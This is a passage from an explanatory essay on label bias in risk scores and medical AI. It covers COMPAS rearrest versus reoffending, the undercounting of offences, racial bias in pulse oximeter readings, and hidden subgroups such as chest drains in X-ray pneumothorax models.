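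In the COMPAS data, White defendants had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 White defendants, with rearrests rounded to 400, and adds 120 hidden recidivists. Fogliato and colleagues chose that level, α = 0.12, because it raises the White reoffending rate to the observed Black rate.

| Labels of the 120 hidden recidivists | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of high-risk people who reoffend |
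|---|---|---|---|
| None added (rearrest as the outcome) | 23% | 48% | 60% |
| All low risk | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Same mix as rearrested defendants | 16% | 48% | 78% |
| All high risk | 4% | 37% | 95% |

Some defenders of COMPAS treated its unequal error rates as a by-product of unequal rearrest rates, which suggests that the gaps would disappear if the two groups offended equally. Setting α at 0.12 tests this, and the gaps grow for most divisions of the hidden recidivists. In the third row of the table, for instance, the White false positive rate falls to 16%, further below the Black rate.

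No amount of hidden offending by White defendants alone can narrow both the false positive and false negative gaps between them and Black defendants. Their false positive rate rises towards the Black rate only if at least 77% of the hidden recidivists had low-risk labels, while their false negative rate falls towards the Black rate only if at most 48% did.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is easier to overturn. The score passed a regression test of calibration for rearrest. If 4% of White defendants were hidden recidivists, meaning they reoffended but were not rearrested, it could fail the same test for reoffending, depending on which scores those people had. At 7%, it would fail whatever their scores. Another test compares the groups at each of the ten score levels. In that test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to make COMPAS fail if all of them had a score of 8. When Fogliato and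 colleagues allowed only about a tenth of the reoffenders at any one level to be hidden, 30 were enough.

These small numbers come from a search for the most damaging arrangement, and score level 8 already had the largest gap between the groups. They mean that passing a calibration test for rearrest is only weak evidence that COMPAS is calibrated for reoffending, but they are not evidence that it is miscalibrated.

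Undetected offending can also undermine a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues trained a score on records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2006, and it overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. The same score could be calibrated to reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders, or 6.9% of all White reoffenders, had reoffended undetected. An agency that recalibrated the score to rearrest would lower White offenders' scores relative to Black offenders' scores, even though the original score may already have been calibrated to reoffending.

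### When another input makes the score worse

A developer might try to improve a score by adding more information, such as where each arrest took place. According to the omitted-variable formula, including a missing variable removes the bias, but only if the outcome itself is sound. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gives a condition under which a new input improves predictions of rearrest and worsens predictions of reoffending. This happens if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the new input is related to rearrest in one direction and to reoffending in the other. (The result assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the new input. It also covers an input that has no relation to reoffending.)

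The paper's main theorem shows why. When a new input is added to a model that predicts rearrest as well as possible,

change in mean squared error against reoffending = V − 2C

Here V is the variance that the new input adds to the predictions among people who are otherwise alike, which is also the amount by which the error against rearrest falls. C is the covariance, among the same people, between the new predictions and actual reoffending. The input helps only if C is more than half of V, so it does harm if C is negative, and even a small positive C may not be enough for it to help.

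Two hypothetical neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 people who commit one offence every year and 1,000 who commit four. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in North and a tenth of those in South. A frequent offender's chance of exactly one arrest in a year is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.25 in North and 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.29 in South. For an occasional offender, it is 0.5 in North and 0.1 in South. The table describes the people who had exactly one arrest last year.

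| Neighbourhood | People with one arrest | Share who are frequent offenders | Average offences next year | Average arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 750 | 33% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| South | 392 | 74% | 3.2 | 0.32 |

Someone in South usually has to commit several offences to get one arrest, so a single arrest there indicates more offending than a single arrest in North. A model given only the arrest record predicts 0.77 arrests for everyone in the table. With neighbourhood as an input, it predicts 1.0 for people in North and 0.32 for those in South, which ranks the less frequent offenders as the greater risk. Adding neighbourhood reduces the mean squared error against next year's arrests from 0.87 to 0.76. But if the court reads the predictions as numbers of offences, adding it raises the error from 4.98 to 5.46. The formula gives the same increase, since V is 0.10 and C is −0.19.

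An analyst who knew each neighbourhood's arrest rate could correct the score by dividing each prediction by that rate. This gives 1.0/0.5 = 2.0 offences in North and 0.32/0.1 = 3.2 in South, which are the correct averages. The model cannot learn this correction from arrest records, because they omit the offences that led to no arrest.

The paper reaches the same conclusion with a linear model in which every variable has a variance of 1 and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Among people with the same past arrests, the covariance between heavy policing and future offending is minus the product of the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of behaviour on arrests, and the persistence of behaviour over time. If each is 0.4, as in the paper's simulation, heavy policing has a covariance of −0.064 with future offending and +0.31 with future arrests.

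There is some evidence that policing varies in this way. The paper cites a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often.

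To test the result on more realistic data, the paper used 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. It had real data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending. Each person got a probability of reoffending that depended on age, past arrests and a number ρ, which set how much more or less likely a person was to reoffend if the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and the other also used the type of district. The smaller model was better at telling simulated reoffenders from other people when ρ was negative, while the larger model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

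The real records cannot determine ρ because they contain arrests, not offences. A department might concentrate its officers in districts where people with the same record really are more likely to reoffend, in which case location would be a useful input. Choosing inputs therefore requires an assumption about how the police work. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* notes that the earlier paper gives no procedure for choosing which inputs to remove, and proposes keeping those that experts consider relevant to the intended goal. It tested this on university admissions, not crime.

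### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

Proxy labels are common in datasets used to study fairness. Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, reviewed 14 of these datasets and found proxy-label bias in 69%. They trained three kinds of classifier to satisfy various fairness measures, then calculated how badly each measure could fail if a given share of the labels were wrong. Even a small share of wrong labels could make the original fairness result meaningless.

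Demographic parity was the most robust measure. It requires the system to select the same share of each group. Because it does not use outcomes, wrong labels cannot change it, but it also does not test whether the system selected the right people. Measures based on false positives and false negatives were less robust. Predictive parity was the most fragile. It requires the predicted outcome to be equally common among the people selected from each group. Defenders of COMPAS had relied on this kind of standard.

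Several problems in the data can together leave almost nothing certain. Using census data on income, Fawkes and colleagues allowed for 5% of the labels being wrong and 5% of the population being missing. Under those assumptions, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows.

A court could reasonably object that such results don't help it decide anything. In the COMPAS data, for example, the score's AUC for rearrest among White defendants was about 0.69. With α at 0.12, its AUC for reoffending could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues call their bounds "fairly wide".

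Fawkes and colleagues reply that analysts should start with few assumptions and then add those they can justify, so that everyone can see which assumption produces the conclusion. If every reoffender within a racial group has the same chance of escaping arrest, those who escape have the same mix of labels as those who are rearrested, as in the third row of the COMPAS table. The actual false negative rate is then exactly 48%, and the bounds on the other rates also narrow. But the assumption is false if police solve some kinds of crime more often than others, and Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

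The reply is convincing but limited. The bounds are wide because information about crime is missing, and narrowing them without that information would be misleading. Wide bounds can still refute a claim that a score is fair because it is calibrated for rearrest, but a court deciding which score to use instead would need an estimate of how often offences lead to arrest.

### Estimates from victims and offenders

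Some researchers regard arrests for violent crime as the least biased label available, because police have less discretion over these arrests and the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches what victims describe. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 states. For robbery and assault, police were generally more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with larger shares of Black offenders. The paper suggests that police may devote fewer resources to the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with police.

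Police files omit crimes that nobody reports, so Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records in Presence of Unreported Crimes*, combined the files with a national survey of victims. Victims were asked about each crime and whether the police knew of it. The researchers used the answers to estimate how the chance of a report depends on circumstances such as the type of crime, any injury and the victim's relationship to the offender. They then weighted each crime in the police files by one divided by its estimated chance of being reported, so a crime with a one-in-four chance counts as four crimes.

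| Violent crimes with one offender | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Share that police know about | 44% | 48% |
| Share of known crimes that lead to arrest | 49% | 37% |
| Share of all crimes that lead to arrest | 21% | 17% |

The last row has standard errors of 7 and 5 percentage points, so the difference between 21% and 17% is uncertain. Among otherwise similar crimes, the difference was close to zero except for robbery, where White offenders were still more likely to be arrested. For violent crime, the racial bias in the label may be small, or it may make White offenders look more dangerous relative to Black offenders. The type of offence mattered much more. About one in five simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with one in twenty sex offences, although the estimate for sex offences is very imprecise. A score trained on arrests could therefore seriously underestimate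 the risk from sex offenders of any race.

Victim surveys record little about drug use or drunk driving, so *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) also uses a survey that asks people about their own offences. Among men who reported these offences, Black men were more likely than White men to report an arrest. The researchers used both surveys to estimate arrest rates by race, sex and age, then divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate to estimate the number of crimes. An arrest rate of 5%, for example, implies 19 undetected offences for every arrest. They then distributed simulated undetected offences among people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, giving more to people with more arrests for the same kind of crime.

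They calculated four risk scores for 10,000 of these people and compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were on average, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Score | People with similar arrest records | People with similar simulated crime records |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
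| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gap grows because a Black person with the same total number of offences tends to have more arrests, and the scores count arrests. The gap remained when Zilka and colleagues varied how they distributed the undetected offences. But they had to apply national arrest rates to a single county, and people may not report their own crimes honestly. They did not find a similar increase in the simulation for Hispanic people, for whom the victim survey had too little data.

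These results are compatible with the estimates for violent crime because the Texas records also include drug offences and drunk driving, where police have more discretion. They make it hard to accept one conclusion about bias for every score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, because social biases affect who gets arrested. That is plausible for drug crime, but the survey evidence gives little support to the idea that arrest records exaggerate Black people's violent offending.

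None of the surveys can yet supply the local arrest rates needed for the correction for North and South. The public version of the victim survey does not identify individual police agencies, and its respondents often never saw who committed a property crime. *Man and machine* suggests trusting studies more when their outcomes depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant appears in court. A court can record appearance directly, and it is the right label for a judge concerned only with attendance, but it cannot replace rearrest for a judge who wants to know whether releasing someone would endanger other people.

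## Oxygen readings that are too high for darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a fingertip clip that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. Darker skin tends to raise the reading, so a patient with dangerously low oxygen may get a reading that looks safe. This is an unusually clear case of a hidden variable because a hospital can check the patient's oxygen with a blood test, whereas nobody can count the crimes that police never hear of.

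Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024), in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, explain how the device works. It shines red and infrared light through the finger, and haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger and briefly reduces the light that gets through. The device compares these dips:

R = (change in red light / average red light) / (change in infrared light / average infrared light)

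It then converts R into a percentage with a calibration curve, which Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write as

reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

Manufacturers find the two constants by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and test their arterial blood. With the textbook values of 110 and 25, an R of 0.64 gives a reading of 94%, and an R of 0.60 gives 95%.

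Dividing each change by the average is meant to cancel out anything that blocks a fixed share of the light, such as bone or skin. Benner and colleagues argue that this fails for melanin, the pigment in skin, because the device's lamps emit a band of wavelengths more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood is shifted towards longer wavelengths, where the two forms of haemoglobin differ less in how much light they absorb. This makes R smaller and the reading higher. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* support part of this account, because pigment made the red signal less responsive to changes in oxygen.

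The calibration labels are sound because the volunteers' blood tests measure oxygen directly. But the same R corresponds to different oxygen levels in people with different skin colors, and the device applies one curve to everyone. Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the people in a typical calibration study have light skin, so the curve fits light-skinned people best.

### Readings checked against arterial blood

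A blood test is a useful check because its errors don't depend on the patient's skin. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within 10 minutes of each other. They looked for hidden hypoxaemia, which they defined as an arterial saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92–96%. Among patients on extra oxygen at the University of Michigan, they found it in 88 of 749 readings from Black patients and 99 of 2,778 from White patients, according to REBEL EM's *Racial Bias with Pulse Oximetry?* The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports a similar ratio in a second group of patients, from many hospitals.

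*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals, using 30,039 pairs from 2013 to 2019. It counted any reading of 92% or more as reassuring. The table shows how often saturation was below 88% despite a reassuring reading.

| Patients | Reassuring reading | Black patients | White patients |
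|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, on extra oxygen | 92–96% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care, many hospitals | 92–96% | 17% | 6% |
| Veterans' hospitals, general wards | 92–100% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The rates on the veterans' wards are surprisingly high for both groups. Staff usually typed in the oximeter readings, and some samples labelled as arterial may have come from veins, so part of the disagreement is probably noise. The difference between the groups is harder to explain as noise. It was 4.0 percentage points after adjustment for age, illness and other factors, and 4.6 points among pairs taken no more than two minutes apart.

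A more serious objection is that these percentages depend on the patients as well as the device. If more Black patients had low oxygen to begin with, a noisy oximeter would miss more cases among them at any given reading, even if skin tone had no effect on its accuracy. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, notes that the studies do not establish how common low oxygen was in each group. The veterans' data partly answer this objection. Median arterial saturation was almost the same for Black and White patients (94.3% and 94.0%), but the median oximeter reading was 97% for Black patients and 95% for White patients.

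Valbuena and colleagues also estimate that the difference in accuracy led to 573,000 additional missed instances among Black patients over the seven years. The estimate assumes that the oximeters were wrong as often when patients had no blood test as when they had one. Doctors tend to order the blood test for patients who worry them, so the true number could be much lower.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) is the largest synthesis. It pooled 15 studies with 732,505 pairs of readings from 207,464 hospital patients. Hidden hypoxaemia was 1.67 times as common among Black patients as among White patients (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90), and 1.39 times as common among patients from other minority groups. Parr and colleagues rated every study at moderate risk of bias and concluded only that the difference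 is "likely". They found no studies of outpatients.

### Skin tone and race

Most of this research relied on race because hospitals do not routinely measure skin pigmentation or record it, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out. Race is a coarse substitute for pigmentation. When researchers compared one group of volunteers with a colour chart, those who identified as Black ranged from 4 to 9, and those who identified as White from 1 to 4. A correction based on race would treat a Black person at 4 the same as a Black person at 9, but differently from a White person at 4.

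Such corrections also vary from study to study. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* (Aoki, Barrant and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that proposed a separate minimum safe reading for each racial group. Both set the minimum at 96% for Black patients, but for Hispanic patients one set it at 92% and the other at 95%.

The error in a patient's own earlier reading may be a better guide. Valbuena and colleagues studied patients with two pairs of oximeter and blood test measurements on the same day. Among White patients with a second oximeter reading of 92%, the chance of hidden hypoxaemia was 2.7% if the first reading had closely matched the blood test and 32% if it had been well above it. For Black patients whose first reading had matched, the chance was 12.9%, but the confidence interval ran from below zero to 29%, so it is unclear whether one good match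 is as reassuring for them.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had given to Covid patients for use at home. In 24 intensive care units, staff clipped the devices to 903 patients just before taking arterial blood, and recorded the skin tone of each patient's hand with a colour-measuring instrument. At the same arterial saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

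The upward shift in readings for darker skin matters because doctors and patients act on thresholds. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When arterial saturation was actually 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin. All five models also read too low at high saturations, where the upward shift brought readings for darker skin closer to the truth. Pulse oximeters are therefore more likely to miss low oxygen in people with dark skin, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

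The usual measure of accuracy barely reflects the problem. Regulators and manufacturers rely on the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the reading and the blood test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects it to be no more than 2% to 3%. Suppose a device's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and are also 1.5 points too high for dark skin. The root-mean-square error for dark skin would be 2.5 points, compared with 2 points without the bias.

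| | Light skin | Dark skin | Test group with 15% dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Chance of a reading above 94% when the true value is 91% | 7% | 23% | 9% |

The device would pass a 3% limit in either group, and its overall error barely differs from its error for light skin. But it would miss low oxygen more than three times as often in patients with dark skin. Martin and colleagues also found, in real data, that random scatter dominated the root-mean-square error and hid the differences in bias.

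### Devices that did well in the laboratory

Some devices may avoid the problem. In *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Barker and Wilson (2022) tested a sensor made by their employer, Masimo, on 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. They lowered the volunteers' oxygen saturation in steps from 100% to 70%. The average error was −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White volunteers. Hidden hypoxaemia appeared in only two pairs of measurements, both from White volunteers.

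Barker and Wilson give several reasons why hospital studies disagree with theirs. Most of those studies mixed devices from different manufacturers, allowed minutes to pass between the reading and the blood test, and did not account for forms of haemoglobin that cannot carry oxygen and can distort the reading. Masimo also calibrates its sensors on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin, and uses extra signal processing.

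The point about manufacturers is well founded. Aoki and colleagues cite a laboratory comparison of three older devices at very low saturations. The gap between dark and light skin was 1.4 points for one device and more than 4 points for the other two. The complaints about method are less convincing. The veterans' data showed the same gap when the delay was at most two minutes, and Sjoding's team used only blood tests that measured the other forms of haemoglobin.

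The volunteers' health may matter more. According to earlier research that Martin and colleagues cite, poor circulation in the fingers, which is common in intensive care, makes the error from skin tone worse. A test on healthy people would miss this. Barker and Wilson provide good evidence about one sensor under favourable conditions, and they call for trials in critically ill patients. They also cite a study of infants with low oxygen in which a Masimo device still had a gap of 1.4 points between dark and light skin, compared with 2.4 points for a competitor.

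### Different light, and different tests

Calibrating on more people with dark skin would not remove the error, according to Benner and colleagues. A curve fitted mainly to dark skin would give readings that are too low for light skin and cause false alarms. They propose using light of a single wavelength, such as laser light, because melanin can dim it without changing its wavelength.

To estimate the benefit, they used the average errors in the research pooled by Parr and colleagues: 1.16 points for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.48, and 0.44 points for White patients, with a standard deviation of 3.80. If errors follow a bell curve, 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients with a reading of 94% have a true saturation below 88%. The wider scatter contributes about as much to this difference as the higher average. They then drew a straight line through the two groups'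 errors and typical melanin levels, and extended it to zero melanin. At that point, the predicted rate of hidden hypoxaemia across all reassuring readings fell from 5.4% to 0.9% for Black patients and from 2.6% to 0.9% for White patients, reductions of 83% and 65%.

These figures are a reason to build and test such a device, but they do not predict how well it would work. The line is drawn through only two points, the melanin measurements came from people other than the patients, and the calculation attributes the whole difference between Black and White patients' errors to melanin. If some of that difference comes from illness or circulation, changing the light will reduce it by less than calculated.

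American testing rules have changed more slowly than the research. Under the current FDA guidance, from 2013, a manufacturer needs only two dark-skinned volunteers or 15% of the test group, whichever is larger. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft replacement, recommends at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands of skin tone. It also recommends that manufacturers show that the error does not differ too much between skin tones. Martin and colleagues welcome this but think the limit may be too loose, because it would allow a 1.5-point difference across roughly the range of skin tones they studied, and differences of that size were associated with many more missed cases in their patients.

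The draft is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FDA listed the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year. Manufacturers continue to advertise average accuracy. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a root-mean-square error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a newly cleared sensor. An error that small leaves less room for a gap between skin tones than the usual limit does, but readers can't tell from it how large the gap is.

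### Systems that rely on the reading

Errors in oximeter readings carry over into software that uses them. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* found that the risk of hidden hypoxaemia reached 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients but at 97% for Black patients. A severity score that gives the same points for the same reading would therefore underrate some Black patients' illness. The study also found that hidden hypoxaemia was more common among patients with higher organ failure scores, and that patients who had it were more likely to die. It did not measure how much the faulty readings changed patients' scores.

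Prediction models provide some direct evidence. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* trained models to estimate the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood from oximeter readings, and checked the estimates against blood tests. The best model's root-mean-square error was about 5% larger for Black patients than for White patients. The difference is small, but this measure does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so it could hide a consistent overestimate.

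That project at least had blood tests as its label. Many hospitals would find it easier to train a model on the oximeter's own readings, for example to warn nurses that a patient's oxygen is about to fall. Let A be the patient's arterial saturation, b the error due to skin pigment, and e random noise:

reading = A + b + e

The error b is present in all of a patient's readings, so a model trained to forecast the next reading learns to include it. If the model's estimate of the true saturation is Â, its forecast is Â + b, and

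forecast − next reading = (Â − A) − e

forecast − arterial saturation = (Â − A) + b

The pigment error cancels in the first line and remains in the second. A developer who checks the forecasts against later readings could find them equally accurate for all skin tones, even if the model failed to warn of low oxygen in patients with dark skin. The inputs and the label contain the same error, as in version (c) of the first section's example. As with race in the health-cost model, adding skin tone as an input could correct the error only if blood tests replaced the readings as the label.

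The reading can also serve as a treatment target. If a machine adjusts a patient's oxygen supply to hold the reading at 94%, and the reading is 1.5 points too high, it will hold the true saturation at 92.5%. Its logs will show every patient on target. Doctors who adjust oxygen by hand to meet a target can make the same mistake. MDedge's *Pulse oximeters lead to less oxygen supplementation for people of color* reports on a study that linked oximeter errors to differences in the oxygen patients received. Fixed cut-offs can cause a similar problem outside hospital. Sjoding told the University of Michigan that patients with emphysema can qualify for oxygen at home if their saturation is below 88%, so a reading that is slightly too high could prevent them from getting it.

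Finding such failures requires arterial blood tests, which are painful and uncommon outside intensive care. On the veterans' wards, staff recorded fewer than two of these tests per 1,000 patient-days with an oximeter reading. An audit can easily miss the patients most at risk from a falsely reassuring reading, because doctors have little reason to order the test when the reading looks normal.

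## Medical image labels that merge different kinds of patient

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal without treatment. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on an X-ray. A hospital that uses software to detect collapsed lungs mainly wants to find untreated patients, but the label "pneumothorax" covers both treated and untreated ones. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined the test images in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They found that 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain in place.

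The collapsed-lung label can be correct for every patient, unlike medical spending, which understated some patients' needs. But it is too coarse for the intended goal, and a model can score well on it by learning to spot drains. Suppose a test set has 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 of them with drains, and a model finds 95% of those with drains and 60% of the others. It finds 88% overall but misses 80 of the 200 untreated patients.

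The drain is an unusual hidden variable because it is visible in the image, but the data don't record which cases have one. Giving the model this information as an extra input would add little and might strengthen the shortcut. The information is useful for testing, because it lets testers measure the model's performance on untreated patients separately.

### Three ways to find the subsets

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets within a label that can affect a model's performance. They describe three ways to measure its effects.

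In schema completion, an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels each test image by subset. This gives precise results for every subset on the list, but the expert may leave out an important one, and new treatments can make the list out of date. In error auditing, someone looks for a pattern in the model's mistakes. A radiologist found the drain problem this way, after noticing how many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain. Auditing takes less work than schema completion, but a rare subset may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice. In algorithmic measurement, a program sorts the images into groups and a person examines the groups with many errors.

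The first two methods produced these results:

| Images | Measure | All cases | Subset where the model did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip X-rays from an Adelaide hospital | Share of fractures found | 98.1% | Subtle fractures, 90.0% |
| Hip X-rays from an Adelaide hospital | Share of fractures found | 98.1% | Cervical fractures (in the neck of the thigh bone), 91.1% |
| MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays | AUC for "abnormal" | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease, 0.76 |
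| CXR14 | AUC for collapsed lung | 0.87 | No chest drain, 0.77 |

The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They doubt that the gap for degenerative joint disease matters to patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or surprising finding.

"Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" proposes four conditions under which a model does worse on a subset of cases: the subset is rare, its visible signs are subtle, its labels are poor, or a misleading cue accompanies the other cases. Subtle hip fractures meet the first two, since they made up only 6% of the fractures. Degenerative disease in MURA meets the third. It was common, but the original labels marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures.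 In X-rays of collapsed lungs, the chest drain is the misleading cue. The experiments cannot separate the four conditions, because most of the weak subsets meet more than one. Rarity alone is clearly not enough, since X-rays showing metal hardware made up only 11% of MURA's abnormal cases and the model did best on them, with an AUC of 0.98.

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* later found a similar problem with subtle signs in mammography. Models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a change in the pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Race was not significantly associated with missed findings, so an audit by race would not have revealed this weakness.

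### Drains and newer models

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models that learn from images paired with text, as the general-purpose model CLIP does. Five of them were better at detecting collapsed lungs with drains than those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset, so its performance had little room to drop when drains were absent.

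*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap when simple classifiers were trained on the internal features of one of the six. The AUC was 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. But this test was less sensitive to the shortcut, because each AUC compared collapsed and healthy lungs within one group. Every image in the drain group had a drain, so spotting it could not help tell them apart. The drain labels were also unreliable. An algorithm had produced the labels for lungs that had not collapsed, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain".

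A performance gap between subgroups is not inevitable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a developer's study of its own model, reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and no meaningful loss of performance in any subgroup tested. The model's unusually comprehensive training may explain the result. Like any schema completion, the study covers only the subgroups somebody thought to define.

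### Searching for groups without group labels

A neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, its internal features, before giving an answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took these features for all test images with the same label and grouped them using k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters. They then compared a cluster in which the model made many errors with one in which it made few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, a difference that a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing. The method failed on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

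Later methods also use the model's predictions. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted one called Domino, which takes image features from a separate model such as CLIP. It chooses the clusters that maximise

Σ over images of log [ Σ over clusters of P(cluster) × P(features | cluster) × P(prediction | cluster)^γ ]

With a larger γ, the clusters depend more on the model's predictions and less on how the images look. On skin lesions, the method found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, of which the model classified only 5% correctly. On chest X-rays, the model's accuracy was below 60% in some clusters and near 90% in most. The X-ray clusters did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity well.

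*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method further on a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 clusters of chest X-rays, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race and other illnesses. The paper concludes that clustering exposes gaps that ordinary audits miss.

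The worst cluster is weak evidence for this. The model correctly classified 98% of the enlarged hearts in it but only 2% of the normal ones, so it gave nearly every image in the cluster a positive prediction. Any set of images chosen for their positive predictions would show the same pattern. The model's overall figures imply that about 58% of all its positive predictions were correct, so 61% accuracy in such a cluster is unsurprising. Because the method uses predictions to form the clusters, it can produce large gaps in error rates without finding a distinct kind of patient.

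One of the more informative clusters contained many patients with pacemakers, and the model's accuracy there was 76%. In a test with artificial marks added to the images, the method separated all four combinations of two marks without being told about either. But the recorded data did not explain some clusters. Two with similar profiles differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model found, although the estimate for one of them was very imprecise.

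In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often clusters recover recorded groups. For each of three datasets, they used the recorded attribute most closely tied to the model's failures: age for retinal photographs, body location for skin lesions, and beam direction for chest X-rays.

| Method | Retinal photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of image features | 37.6% | 29.1% | 72.2% |
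| ExMap, which clusters maps of the image areas that influenced each prediction | 37.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |
| CAPRA, the paper's own method | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |

Good agreement is easier to reach on the X-rays because the attribute has two main values and one is usually much more common. CAPRA did far better on the other two datasets, but it needs someone to list the attributes that define the groups, such as age or image quality. It trains classifiers to guess these attributes and adjusts the guesses using a small set of images for which the attributes are known. On the retinal photographs, knowing the attributes for 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

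### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change the training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Worst-group training minimises the loss of the worst-served group instead. When the groups are unknown, a cautious developer could try to protect every possible group above a chosen size:

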